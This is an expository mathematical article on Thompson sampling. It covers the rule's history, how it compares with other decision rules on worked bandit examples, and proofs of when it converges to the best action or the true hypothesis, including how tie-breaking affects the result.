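# Thompson sampling under model uncertainty: whether it finds the true hypothesis, and what its early mistakes can cost

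## The rule, and what it would mean for it to find the truth

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, is a rule for acting repeatedly while unsure how the world works. The agent, which could be a doctor, a company or a program, keeps a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. In every round it draws one hypothesis at random according to those probabilities, does what would be best if that hypothesis were true, sees what happens, and revises the probabilities.

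Much of the theory concerns a simple setting called the multi-armed bandit. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, explain the name with a gambler at a slot machine that has several levers, or arms, each with its own unknown payout rate. The gambler can keep pulling the arm with the best record so far, or try other arms in case one of them is better. Choosing which advertisement to show on a website poses the same problem. The tutorial lists Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among the companies that have used Thompson sampling.

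Does Thompson sampling eventually identify the true hypothesis, or does it only end up acting as well as if it had? What does the agent lose along the way? To answer these questions clearly, we first need to define a few terms.

### Hypotheses, weights and evidence

In this literature, a hypothesis is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation, including rewards, for every history of actions and observations and every next action. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) calls such a rule an environment; other authors call it a model. The prior is the probability the agent gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, and the posterior is the probability after the data so far. "Weight" below means the current posterior probability.

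Suppose a doctor has three treatments. Treatment C is old and cures 60% of patients. Treatments A and B are new, and the doctor has two hypotheses about them.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | A cures | B cures | C cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.6 | 70% | 0% | 60% |
| H2 | 0.4 | 20% | 100% | 60% |

A cure counts as a reward of 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose the doctor gives A to a patient and it works. That result had probability 0.7 under H1 and 0.2 under H2, so H1 made it 3.5 times as probable. This number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule in its odds form says to multiply by it:

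$$\frac{w_{\text{new}}(H_1)}{w_{\text{new}}(H_2)} = \frac{w_{\text{old}}(H_1)}{w_{\text{old}}(H_2)} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{result} \mid H_2)}$$

A's success raises the odds on H1 from 1.5 (0.6 to 0.4) to 5.25, which is a weight of 0.84. If A had failed, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the weight of H1 would have dropped to 0.36. A result from C does not change the weights, because both hypotheses give it the same probability. The doctor's choice of A is not evidence for either hypothesis, because the hypotheses assign probabilities to results and not to the doctor's choices.

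The gap under a hypothesis is the difference in expected reward between the best action and the next best. It is 0.1 under H1, where A is best and C is next, and 0.4 under H2, where B is best and C is next. Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with someone who knew the true hypothesis from the start. If H2 is true and the doctor gives C to a hundred patients, the expected regret is 40 cures.

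Regret can be measured in two ways, and bounds on one do not automatically apply to the other. Leike and colleagues compute it for one fixed true environment, while Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, also average it over the prior. A hypothesis that began with little weight hardly affects this average, so an agent can have low average regret and still have very high regret in the unlikely world where that hypothesis is true.

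### The rule and where it came from

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) sets out the procedure as a short loop. In the terms used here:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, each with probability equal to its current weight.
2. Take the action that is best if the drawn hypothesis is true.
3. Observe the result and collect the reward.
4. Update all the weights by Bayes' rule, and go back to step 1.

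In step 1, the agent draws a hypothesis about how often a treatment works. Russo and colleagues warn that this is commonly misread as drawing an imaginary result for the next patient. Once the doctor is certain of H1, every draw yields H1, and the doctor always uses A. A doctor equally certain of H1 who instead simulated one patient per treatment and followed the simulated cures would see C succeed and A fail in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of rounds, and would go on choosing the worse treatment at least that often forever.

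Versions of the rule differ on how long the agent keeps a drawn hypothesis. With separate patients, it makes sense to draw a new one each time. When a good outcome takes several coordinated steps, constant redrawing can keep the agent from finishing any plan, so Leike and colleagues have it follow the drawn hypothesis for long enough to cover most of the future reward it cares about.

William R. Thompson, of Yale's pathology department, published the idea in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (Thompson, 1933). He was interested in planning research, and he saw no objection to "the use of data, however meagre, as a guide to action" when somebody has to act before more data can arrive. He restated the proposal and gave a reason for it in *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935). Let P be the probability that the first of two treatments is the better one,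 and Q = 1 − P. The usual practice was to treat both alike until some threshold was reached and then drop one entirely. Thompson wanted the first treatment's share of patients, f, to rise smoothly with P. The risk of giving a patient the first treatment when it is the worse one is then Qf, and the matching risk for the second is P(1 − f). These risks are equal only if f = P, which makes the total risk 2PQ.

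This argument for f = P rests on fairness between two kinds of error. That choice does not minimise the total risk, Qf + P(1 − f), which is smallest when every patient gets whichever treatment currently looks better. A one-round calculation cannot measure how much learning would be lost that way.

Thompson also built a machine for making the draw. He folded the lid of a cardboard box into a triangle and put in ball bearings, some dulled in copper sulphate, with the number of each kind set by the trials so far. He shook the box, let the balls line up along the long side, and used their order to choose the treatment. In four runs of 40 simulated patients, with one treatment that always failed and another that failed half the time, the box assigned 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients to the treatment that always failed. He extended the machine to more than two treatments, but conceded that he could no longer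 say each treatment's share was its probability of being best. The modern rule removes that difficulty by drawing a whole hypothesis at once.

According to Russo and colleagues, researchers mostly ignored the idea for decades, though several rediscovered it independently, until two influential articles reported how well it performed in practice.

### Four rules on one table

Three other rules will keep coming up, so it is worth running all four on the doctor's table.

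The one-step Bayesian rule takes the action with the highest expected reward this round, averaged over the hypotheses. For A that is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50, for B it is 0.40, and for C it is 0.60, so the doctor uses C.

The plurality rule picks the action that is best under the largest total weight of hypotheses, regardless of the sizes of the rewards. A is best under H1, which has weight 0.6, so the doctor uses A.

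Thompson sampling gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. It never gives C, because C isn't the best option under either hypothesis, even though it is decent under both.

Bayes-optimal planning chooses a whole plan, taking into account what the planner will learn from each action. For example, a doctor with exactly two patients can expect 1.20 cures from using C twice. Starting with B yields only 0.40 expected cures on the first patient, but the result shows which hypothesis is true. The second patient then gets the right treatment, which yields 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82 expected cures, for a total of 1.22. Starting with A yields at most 1.13. The planner therefore starts with B, even though it is the least likely of the three to cure the first patient.

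| Rule | First patient | Expected cures, two patients | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step Bayesian | C | 1.20 | 0.44 |
| Plurality | A | 1.13 | 0.51 |
| Thompson sampling | A (0.6) or B (0.4) | 1.12 | 0.52 |
| Bayes-optimal planning | B | 1.22 | 0.42 |

Thompson sampling comes last for a single patient, but over a hundred patients it comes close to the best possible result. The one-step doctor always gives C, whose results never change the weights, and expects 60 cures. A doctor who knew the truth would expect 82, and one using Thompson sampling expects a little over 81. If H1 is true, a single failure of B rules out H2, so the doctor using Thompson sampling loses at most 0.7 of an expected cure in total. If H2 is true, that doctor loses 0.8 of an expected cure for each patient who gets A, but only until B is first tried. With other numbers, the plurality rule can also get stuck.

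The usual reason for not always planning is that fully Bayesian planning is computationally intractable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this reason and describes Thompson sampling as a common approximation. In the planning problem Qu and colleagues describe, each possible set of weights is a state, each action moves the agent from one state to another through Bayes' rule, and the planner has to find the best route through all of them. For bandits whose rewards are discounted by a constant factor each round, the Gittins index gives the exact solution. Thompson sampling draws once from the posterior and acts on the draw, without solving this planning problem.

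Calling Thompson sampling an approximation of the planner may be misleading, though, because the two can behave very differently. Leike and colleagues construct a family of *n* bandits in which the first arm always gives a reward of 1 − ε, slightly less than 1. One other arm, different in each bandit, gives exactly 1, and the rest give 0. If the agent discounts the future enough, the planner always chooses the first arm. Thompson sampling tries about *n*/2 arms on average before finding the best one. With a hundred bandits, a hundred rounds and ε = 0.01, the planner's regret is 1 and Thompson sampling's is about 50.

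Qu and colleagues also ask what Thompson sampling could be said to optimise, if not the planner's objective. For two arms, their formula implies that its expected reward next round falls short of a fully informed agent's by half the covariance between the difference in the arms' mean rewards and the sign of that difference. This covariance is large when the agent is unsure which arm is better and the mean rewards may differ a lot, and it shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain which is better. Thompson sampling therefore acts like a greedy rule restrained by the agent's remaining uncertainty. The amount of restraint is not ideal. In their simulations with one known arm and one unknown arm, a planner that minimised the sum of squared expected regrets had substantially lower cumulative regret than Thompson sampling.

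### Probability matching, and Garrabrant's version of it

The 0.6 and 0.4 in the doctor's case are no accident. Under Thompson sampling the agent takes each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given what the agent knows. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) writes this as

$$P(A_t = a \mid \text{history}) = P(A^* = a \mid \text{history}),$$

where A_t is the action the agent takes and A* is the action that is really best. The name for this property is probability matching. It holds because the drawn hypothesis and the true one have the same distribution as far as the agent can tell, so the best actions under them do too. (This assumes a single best action under each hypothesis; ties complicate it.) The agent never has to compute the probabilities. One draw produces them automatically, which is much of the rule's practical appeal.

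Russo and colleagues give an example of how matching directs exploration. An agent has tried two actions a thousand times each and expects success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. It has tried a third action only a few times and also expects a success rate of 0.4. Thompson sampling chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third actions have the same expected reward, but the agent explores only the third because only the third has a real chance of being the best.

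The mathematician Scott Garrabrant reaches the same probabilities in a different way in his essay series *Geometric Rationality*. The geometric expectation of a quantity is found by averaging its logarithm and then exponentiating the result, so it multiplies possibilities together where an ordinary average adds them. Garrabrant states that Thompson sampling maximises the geometric expectation, over the agent's hypotheses, of the probability of choosing the best action.

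The proof takes a few lines. Let q_a be the total weight of the hypotheses under which action *a* is best, and let p_a be the probability with which the agent takes *a*. If a hypothesis with best action *a* is true, the agent chooses correctly with probability p_a. Maximising the geometric expectation therefore means maximising

$$\sum_a q_a \log p_a \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a p_a = 1.$$

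If we introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each p_a to zero, we get q_a/p_a = λ, so p_a = q_a/λ. The p's and the q's each sum to one, so λ = 1 and p_a = q_a. The logarithm is concave, so this is a maximum. An action that is not best under any hypothesis gets probability zero.

With an ordinary expectation instead of a geometric one, the objective becomes the sum of q_a p_a. The plurality rule maximizes this sum by putting all the probability on the action with the largest q_a. In the doctor's case, always using A scores 0.6 on the ordinary average but zero on the geometric one, because it would certainly be wrong under H2. Mixing the two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 scores about 0.51 on the geometric average, slightly more than the 0.50 for an even split.

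The derivation is correct, but it only redescribes the rule. It gives a reason to follow the rule only to someone who already wants a high geometric expectation of being right. Garrabrant's motive is something like proportional representation, where each hypothesis gets influence in proportion to its weight, no matter how large the rewards at stake if it is true.

So it matters what counts as one hypothesis. If the doctor merged H1 and H2 into a single hypothesis, with a 60% chance of H1 and a 40% chance of H2, it would give A, B and C success rates of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60 for the first patient, and Thompson sampling would choose C. Merging doesn't affect the one-step rule, which already averages over the hypotheses. Leike and colleagues note an extreme case in which the agent's list includes the Bayesian mixture of all its hypotheses and the prior puts nearly all its weight on that mixture.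 Thompson sampling then follows the Bayes-optimal plan most of the time.

### Three meanings of learning the truth

The claim that Thompson sampling learns the truth can mean three things. The first is that the weight of the true hypothesis goes to one. The second is that the probability of taking an action that is best under the true hypothesis goes to one. The third, called asymptotic optimality, is that the value the agent obtains approaches the best possible from its present position.

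If the agent redraws every round, probability matching makes the chance of a right action at least the weight of the true hypothesis. A weight of 0.99 on the truth therefore gives at least a 99% chance of a right action. If rewards also lie between 0 and 1 and each round is separate, the expected loss in a round is at most the chance of a wrong action. Right weights therefore lead to right actions, and right actions lead to optimal value, but an agent can get optimal value without right actions, or take right actions without right weights.

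The doctor's actions can become correct even if the weight on the true hypothesis never approaches 1. This happens if H1 is true and the doctor also considers a third hypothesis, H3, which starts with the same weight as H1 and is identical to it except that B cures 10% of patients. The first time the doctor tries B, it fails, which rules out H2. A is now the best treatment under both remaining hypotheses, so the doctor never uses B again. Since H1 and H3 differ only on B, their weights stay at about 0.53 and 0.47 forever. Every later patient gets the right treatment, though the doctor remains almost evenly split on which hypothesis is true. H1 and H3 have become observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the same predictions for everything the agent goes on doing.

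Value can likewise approach the optimum while the actions stay wrong. Suppose two actions differ in expected reward by 1/*t* in round *t*. An agent that always picks the worse one still loses less and less per round. Leike and colleagues point to a more troubling case, the trap, which is a state from which the agent can never recover the lost reward. An agent in a trap meets the definition of asymptotic optimality because all actions there are equally bad, and so all count as optimal.

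A plan can be optimal under its own prior without finding the truth. Qu and colleagues cite Rothschild's 1974 proof that the plan maximising expected discounted reward in a bandit eventually settles on a single arm with probability one, and that with positive probability it settles on the wrong arm and plays it forever. The plan is still optimal under its prior because, by the time it stops exploring, further tests are expected to lose more reward than they gain.

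The published proofs establish different results. Leike and colleagues prove that, for any countable list of hypotheses that includes the truth, the expected shortfall from the best attainable value goes to zero. By their account, Ortega and Braun had proved in 2010 that the action probabilities themselves converge to those of the optimal policy, but only for a finite list and under two rather strong technical assumptions. Garrabrant's claim for the rule is also about actions. Leike and colleagues say that the posterior concentrates on environments the agent cannot distinguish from the true one, and in general not on the true one itself. Proving that the weight of the true hypothesis goes to one requires a further assumption, that every rival keeps differing from it in its predictions about the results of actions the agent continues to take.

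## Proofs for a finite set of hypotheses

The simplest proof that Thompson sampling finds the right action assumes a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one, with a prior probability above zero. It also assumes that each action's reward arrives immediately and that, under the true hypothesis, the gap never drops below some fixed positive number. Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent takes the best action goes to one. The one-step Bayesian rule and the plurality rule lack this guarantee, and a small example shows why.

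### The path with the wolves

In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant imagines a hypothesis that is true except for its prediction that wolves will eat the agent after one particular action. In a numerical version of this example, a walker chooses each day between a known path and a new one. A successful trip is worth 1 and a failed trip 0. Here the wolves only make that day's trip fail, and the walker can set out again the next morning.

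| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Known path succeeds | New path succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wolves (true) | 0.1 | 50% | 80% |
| Wolves | 0.9 | 50% | 20% |

Under the one-step rule, the new path is worth 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 and the known path 0.5, so the walker takes the known path. The known path's results have the same probability under both hypotheses, so the weights stay at 0.1 and 0.9 and the walker makes the same choice every day, losing an average of 0.3 successful trips per day forever. The plurality rule also chooses the known path, because that path is best under the hypothesis with 0.9 of the weight. The walker updates correctly under both rules, but the wolves hypothesis survives because the walker never tries the new path and so never gets evidence against it.

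With Thompson sampling, the walker takes the new path one day in ten at first. A success there has probability 0.8 under the true hypothesis and 0.2 under the wolves hypothesis, so each success multiplies the odds on the true hypothesis by 4 and each failure divides them by 4.

| Results on the new path so far | Odds on the truth | Weight of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 1 to 36 | 0.03 |
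| None | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| One success | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| Two successes | 16 to 9 | 0.64 |
| Three successes | 64 to 9 | 0.88 |

The new path really succeeds four times in five, so the odds on the truth rise in the long run, and as they rise the walker takes this informative path more often. An early failure slows this down a lot, because it leaves the truth with a weight of 1/37, and the walker then waits 37 days on average before taking the new path again.

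### Incomplete learning

Economists call it incomplete learning when an agent's choices stop producing useful evidence before the agent has learned which action is best. The classic example is Rothschild's 1974 proof that an optimal plan can settle on the wrong arm.

The one-step rule gets stuck much more easily than an optimal plan because it ignores the future benefit of testing a new path. A walker with 35 days ahead and no discounting should try the new path, despite its low value of 0.26. For example, the walker could try it once, try it again if the first trip succeeds, and adopt it permanently if both do. This plan beats staying on the known path. The tests lose 0.27 of a successful trip on average. But both succeed with probability 0.1, and the new path is then worth 0.084 of a successful trip more per day than the known one, which is enough to make up for the tests over the remaining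 33 days.

Incomplete learning can also happen at an action that is best under none of the hypotheses. Andrew McLennan studied such a case in 1984, with a seller who faces one of two demand curves and can set any price. Suppose a customer buys at price *p* with probability 1 − *p* under one hypothesis and 0.6 − *p*/3 under the other, and the seller gives each hypothesis a weight of one half. The average probability of a sale is then 0.8 − 2*p*/3, which makes 0.6 the price with the highest expected revenue. At exactly that price, both hypotheses give a 40% chance of a sale. The seller therefore learns nothing from sales and keeps the price at 0.6, although the best price is either 0.5 or 0.9. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi showed in 2012 that the one-step rule can lead to incomplete learning in pricing problems with two possible demand models. A seller using Thompson sampling would charge 0.5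 or 0.9, and at both prices the hypotheses give different chances of a sale.

### Exploring on a schedule

A common fix for the one-step rule is to add random exploration. Suppose the walker follows the rule except on a small fixed fraction of days, chosen at random, when a coin flip decides between the paths. The walker then keeps trying the new path, so the weight of the wolves hypothesis goes to zero. But because of the coin flips, the walker also keeps taking the worse path long after there is nothing left to learn.

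It might seem better to let the exploration fade, for example by tossing the coin with probability 1/*t* on day *t*. The total number of tosses still grows without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. Garrabrant points out that this can fail if the rival hypothesis predicts wolves only on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On all other days both hypotheses give the new path an 80% chance, so those trips provide no evidence. The expected number of tosses on the days that matter is only 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. The chance that the walker never takes the new path on any of those days is

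$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 \times \tfrac78 \times \cdots \approx 0.29.$$

In that case the walker stays on the known path on every power of two forever.

A slower schedule would work against this rival, but any schedule that falls to zero can fail against some other one. If the exploration rate falls to zero, there is a sequence of days spaced far enough apart that their exploration probabilities have a finite sum. A hypothesis that predicts wolves on exactly those days may then never be refuted. Under Thompson sampling, the walker's chance of exploring on day 1,024 depends on the current weight of the true hypothesis, not on the date. On ordinary days, when the new path is best under both hypotheses, the walker doesn't explore at all.

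### The truth keeps some of its weight

For Thompson sampling to work in general, the weight of the true hypothesis must not drain away through bad luck. Let *h*\* be the true hypothesis, *h* any hypothesis on the list, and w_t(*h*) its weight after *t* rounds. Let L_t(*h*) be the likelihood ratio of *h* to *h*\* on all the results so far. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{1}{w_t(h^*)} = \sum_h \frac{w_0(h)}{w_0(h^*)}\,L_t(h).$$

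Now consider one more round. Whatever action the agent takes, a result *o* occurs with its true probability p\*(*o*) and multiplies the ratio by p_h(*o*)/p\*(*o*). The expected multiplier is

$$\sum_o p^*(o)\,\frac{p_h(o)}{p^*(o)} = \sum_o p_h(o) \le 1,$$

where the sum covers the results that are possible under the truth. So the expected next value of L_t(*h*) is never above its present value. The same holds for the inverse weight 1/w_t(*h*\*), which is a sum of such ratios with fixed positive coefficients. A quantity with this property is a supermartingale.

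For the walker, the inverse weight of the truth starts at 10. A trip along the new path changes it to 3.25 with probability 0.8 or to 37 with probability 0.2, so its expected value is still exactly 10. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, proved that the expected value stays the same if every result that is possible under a rival is also possible under the truth. Otherwise it can fall, as it does in the earlier medical example when H1 is true and the doctor tries treatment B. The treatment is then certain to fail, and the failure rules out H2 and lowers the inverse weight of H1 from 1.67 to 1.

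"Expected" here means expected under the true hypothesis, where the chance of success on the new path is 0.8 and the expected weight of the truth after one trip is 0.25. If the walker instead averages over both hypotheses, the chance of success is 0.26, and the expected weight of the truth after a trip is 0.26 × 0.308 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.10, the same as before the trip. *Asymptotic Convergence of Thompson Sampling* (2020) starts from this kind of average and finds that the action probabilities have no drift either.

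An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 turns the supermartingale property into a limit on bad luck. Consider a gambler who starts with one dollar, plays only fair or unfavourable games, and never borrows. The chance that the gambler ever holds *k* dollars is at most 1/*k*. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching *k* dollars. The expected holding is then at least *k* times the chance of getting there, and it cannot exceed the original dollar. For the inverse weight, this gives

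$$P\big(w_t(h^*) \le d\,w_0(h^*) \text{ for some } t\big) \le d.$$

The true hypothesis therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its prior weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses Ville's inequality in the same way, and Liu and Li derive a closely related bound for two hypotheses.

In the wolves example, the bound is close to the actual probability. The truth's weight starts at 0.1, and net failures on the new path bring it to 1/37 or below with probability 1/4, compared with a bound of 0.27. They bring it to 1/145 or below with probability 1/16, compared with a bound of 0.069.

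Since *d* can be as small as we like, with probability one the weight of the truth always stays above some positive number, which depends on chance.

### Why the right action wins

This argument holds however the agent chooses its actions, so the true hypothesis also keeps its weight under the one-step rule. In the wolves example, that weight stays at exactly 0.1, which is too small to change what the walker does. Under Thompson sampling, a positive lower bound on the weight of the true hypothesis is also a lower bound on the chance of taking the best action, so the agent takes that action infinitely often.

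Next, we want to show that the likelihood ratio L_t(*h*) goes to zero for any rival *h* that disagrees with the truth infinitely often about which action is best. L_t(*h*) is a nonnegative supermartingale, so by Doob's convergence theorem it converges to a finite limit with probability one. If that limit were positive, the rival would keep a positive share of the weight, because the truth keeps a positive share, and the agent would keep drawing both hypotheses.

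Look at a round in which *a* is the best action under the truth and *b* is the best under the rival. Write μ\* and μ_h for the expected rewards under the two hypotheses, and Δ for the lower limit on the gap under the truth. Rearranging the terms gives

$$[\mu^*(a)-\mu_h(a)] + [\mu_h(b)-\mu^*(b)] = [\mu^*(a)-\mu^*(b)] + [\mu_h(b)-\mu_h(a)] \ge \Delta.$$

The first bracket on the right is at least Δ and the second is at least zero. So the rival's prediction errors about *a* and *b*, on the left, add up to at least Δ, and at least one of them is Δ/2 or more. In the wolves example, the rival's error is zero for the known path and 0.6 for the new one.

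The agent takes *a* when it draws the truth and *b* when it draws the rival, so in each such round, with probability at least some fixed positive number, it takes an action for which the rival's predictions are wrong. Over infinitely many such rounds, the agent takes such actions infinitely often with probability one.

Each such action has at least a fixed chance of shrinking the ratio L_t(*h*) by at least a fixed proportion. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the expected rewards differ by Δ/2, then the two hypotheses' probability distributions over the possible results are at least Δ/2 apart in total variation distance. The multiplier on L_t(*h*) therefore falls short of 1 by at least Δ/2 on average, counting a multiplier above 1 as no shortfall. Since the shortfall can never exceed 1, it must be at least Δ/4 with probability at least Δ/4. Hence the ratio shrinks by a proportion of at least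 Δ/4 infinitely often. This would be impossible if the ratio converged to a positive number, so its limit must be zero, and the rival's weight also goes to zero.

Every rival hypothesis therefore either has weight that tends to zero or disagrees with the truth only finitely many times. Because the list is finite, the rivals whose weight does not tend to zero all stop disagreeing with the truth after some round. From then on, only rivals whose weight tends to zero can lead to a wrong action. There are finitely many of them, so their total weight also tends to zero, and the probability of taking the best action tends to one.

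If every rival disagrees with the truth infinitely often, as the wolves hypothesis does, the weight of the truth also goes to one. A rival that comes to agree with the truth about every choice can keep its weight, as H3 did in the medical example. The fixed gap sets a minimum size for the prediction errors, so the argument fails if the gap can shrink towards zero. It also fails if two actions tie under the truth.

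### What Garrabrant's sketch leaves out

Garrabrant sketches an argument for the same conclusion. He observes that each time the agent takes a wrong action, every hypothesis that gave that action a higher value than the best action loses weight, on average, relative to the truth. If the gap is bounded away from zero, this loss has a lower limit, so any hypothesis that disagrees with the truth infinitely often loses all its relative weight.

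The conclusion is right, but the first step fails for the wolves hypothesis. When there are no wolves, the wrong action is to take the known path, and the wolves hypothesis predicts perfectly there. However long the walker stays on that path, the hypothesis loses no weight relative to the truth. It loses weight only when the walker takes the right action. A complete proof therefore has to show that the agent keeps taking the right action, which is the purpose of the bound on the truth's weight.

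"On average" here refers to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Each trip on the new path multiplies the wolves hypothesis's likelihood ratio by 1/4 with probability 0.8 and by 4 with probability 0.2. The average multiplier is exactly 1, but the logarithm of the ratio falls by an average of 0.83 per trip. The ratio usually shrinks, but its average stays constant because the ratio becomes very large in rare runs of bad luck.

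Garrabrant's first step does describe rivals that are too optimistic about a bad action. Suppose the new path succeeds 20% of the time, but the rival hypothesis gives it 80%. The known path is now the best action, and both hypotheses predict the same results there. Only taking the new path can provide evidence against the rival, and the walker takes it only after drawing the rival. As the rival loses weight, the walker tests it less often.

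Gopalan, Mannor and Mansour (2013), in *Thompson Sampling for Complex Online Problems*, worked out how many wrong choices each kind of rival can cause. They assume finitely many actions and observations, a finite list that includes the truth, and a single best action. They also assume that no hypothesis gives any result a probability too close to zero or one, which excludes the doctor's table with its treatment that always works or always fails. Their analysis starts from an approximation to the weights:

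$$w_t(h) \lesssim w_0(h)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_a N_t(a)\,D_a(h)\Big).$$

Here N_t(*a*) is the number of times the agent has taken action *a*, and D_a(*h*) is the average drop in the log-likelihood ratio of *h* to the true hypothesis each time it does so. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses' predictions, which is zero if the predictions are the same and positive otherwise.

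A rival that is wrong about the best action, like the wolves hypothesis, loses weight exponentially fast, because the agent takes the best action in at least a constant fraction of rounds. The overly optimistic rival loses weight only when the agent makes a mistake. Over *T* rounds, the agent has to make enough mistakes for this rival's total loss to reach about log *T*. Its weight is then around 1/*T*, so the agent can expect to draw it only about once more in *T* rounds.

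Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all large enough *T*, the number of wrong choices is at most a constant plus a term that grows like log *T*. With the walker's numbers, the optimistic rival loses 0.83 on average from each trip down the wrong path, so the log *T* term comes to about 8 wrong trips in a thousand days and about 17 in a million. This supports Garrabrant's remark that an agent using Thompson sampling ends up almost never exploring, in the sense that the fraction of exploring rounds goes to zero. The constant can be large, though Gopalan and colleagues believe it comes from their method of proof, since it hardly showed up in their numerical results.

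The growing term can also be smaller when one action provides evidence about others. If a rival hypothesis makes wrong predictions about several actions, taking any of them helps to eliminate it, so the agent doesn't need to rule out every bad action separately.

### Ortega and Braun's theorem

Three years earlier, in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*, Ortega and Braun (2010) had proved a convergence theorem for a more general version of Thompson sampling, which they call the Bayesian control rule. Each hypothesis comes with a policy, a rule for choosing actions that can be random. The agent draws a hypothesis and takes its next action from that hypothesis's policy. In their longer paper of the same year, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, they derive the rule by finding the agent that stays closest, on average, to the one designed for the true environment,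 with closeness again measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The derivation treats the agent's own actions as interventions, not as evidence. This matters in the wolves example, where a walker who draws the wolves hypothesis takes the known path. If the walker treated that choice as evidence, the choice would have probability one under the wolves hypothesis and zero under the true hypothesis, whose policy always takes the new path. The true hypothesis would then have a 90% chance of losing all its weight on the first day, before the walker had learned anything about either path.

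Under the theorem, the action probabilities converge to those of the true hypothesis's policy. The theorem requires a finite list of hypotheses and two other conditions, boundedness and consistency. The longer paper describes its assumptions as mild, but the wolves example supports Leike and colleagues' harsher view of them.

Boundedness limits how far the sum of the log-likelihood ratios can deviate from its expected value over any set of rounds in which the agent follows one particular policy. For every δ above zero, there must be a constant *C* such that the sum stays within *C* of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. The same *C* must work for every length of time and every choice of rounds.

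For the walker, each trip along the new path adds or subtracts log 4 (about 1.39), with a standard deviation of 1.11. The random part of the total grows with the square root of the number of trips, typically reaching around 11 after a hundred trips and 111 after ten thousand, so no fixed *C* can work. The same thing happens in any bandit where the agent keeps collecting independent, noisy evidence about two hypotheses, yet the longer paper's first worked example is a noisy bandit.

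Ortega and Braun use boundedness to show that, with high probability, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis stays above a positive floor. Ville's inequality proves this without any such condition and shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the floor can be set at δ times its prior weight.

Ortega and Braun define the core of the true hypothesis as the set of hypotheses that the agent cannot tell apart from it while following the true policy. Their consistency condition requires every hypothesis in the core to have a policy that converges to the true policy. They compare this to the sure-thing principle in decision theory, under which the choice should be the same if two hypotheses agree about everything that matters to it.

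The overly optimistic rival breaks this condition. If the known path is really the best, a walker who always takes it will never find evidence against the rival, so the rival is in the core, but its policy is to take the new path. Consistency therefore rules out an ordinary bandit problem that Thompson sampling handles well, because the agent sometimes draws the rival, tries the new path, and learns that the rival is wrong. Ortega and Braun are concerned with a worse case, in which two hypotheses with different policies agree about the results of both policies, so switching between them never produces evidence. That cannot happen with immediate rewards and a fixed gap, because two hypotheses that agree about the rewards of both actions must rank them in the same order, and can favour different actions only if the two actions tie.

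The theorem does have a broader scope than the argument from immediate rewards, because it allows delayed rewards and policies and predictions that depend on the whole history. In this setting, a policy may have to run for many rounds before it reaches a situation where the hypotheses differ, and the argument from immediate rewards doesn't determine how long the agent should follow that policy.

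## What ties do to the proof

The proof for a finite list needs one action to be best by a margin that stays above some fixed positive amount. In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, the essay in the series that deals with Thompson sampling, Garrabrant states the matching rule "modulo confusing stuff related to ties, which we can ignore". Ignoring ties is fairly safe for claims about reward, but much less safe for claims about what the agent learns or which actions it ends up taking.

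### Two best actions under one hypothesis

In a variant of the earlier example, the walker still chooses each day between a known path and a new one, but the two paths are equally good if there are no wolves.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Known path succeeds | New path succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wolves (true) | 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| Wolves | 0.9 | 50% | 20% |

A walker who draws the wolves hypothesis takes the known path, but one who draws the true hypothesis has two equally good paths, so "do what would be best" does not determine a choice. Thompson sampling needs a rule for breaking the tie, and the long-run outcome depends on that rule.

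| When the paths tie, take | New path on day one | Final weight of the truth | Final share of the new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| the known path | 0% | 0.1 | 0 |
| either, by coin flip | 5% | 1 | 1/2 |
| the new path | 10% | 1 | 1 |

Under the first rule, the walker never leaves the known path, where both hypotheses predict the same results, so the weights never change. Under the other two, the walker keeps taking the new path now and then. Each trip there adds an average of 0.22 to the log odds of the true hypothesis, and the wolves hypothesis eventually loses all its weight. The walker loses no reward under any of the rules, because both paths succeed half the time. But whether the walker learns the truth depends on the rule, and the hypotheses and prior don't determine which rule to use.

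The matching identity also depends on the tie-breaking rule. Write τ_h(*a*) for the probability that the rule picks action *a* when the agent has drawn hypothesis *h*. Then

$$P(A_t = a \mid \text{history}) = \sum_h w_t(h)\,\tau_h(a).$$

The probability that Thompson sampling chooses action *a* equals the probability that *a* is the best action only if we use the same rule to break ties in both cases. By contrast, the probability that a path is among the best, ties included, is 1 for the known path and 0.1 for the new one. These add up to 1.1, but the probabilities of choosing each path on a given day must add up to 1, so they can't both equal these values.

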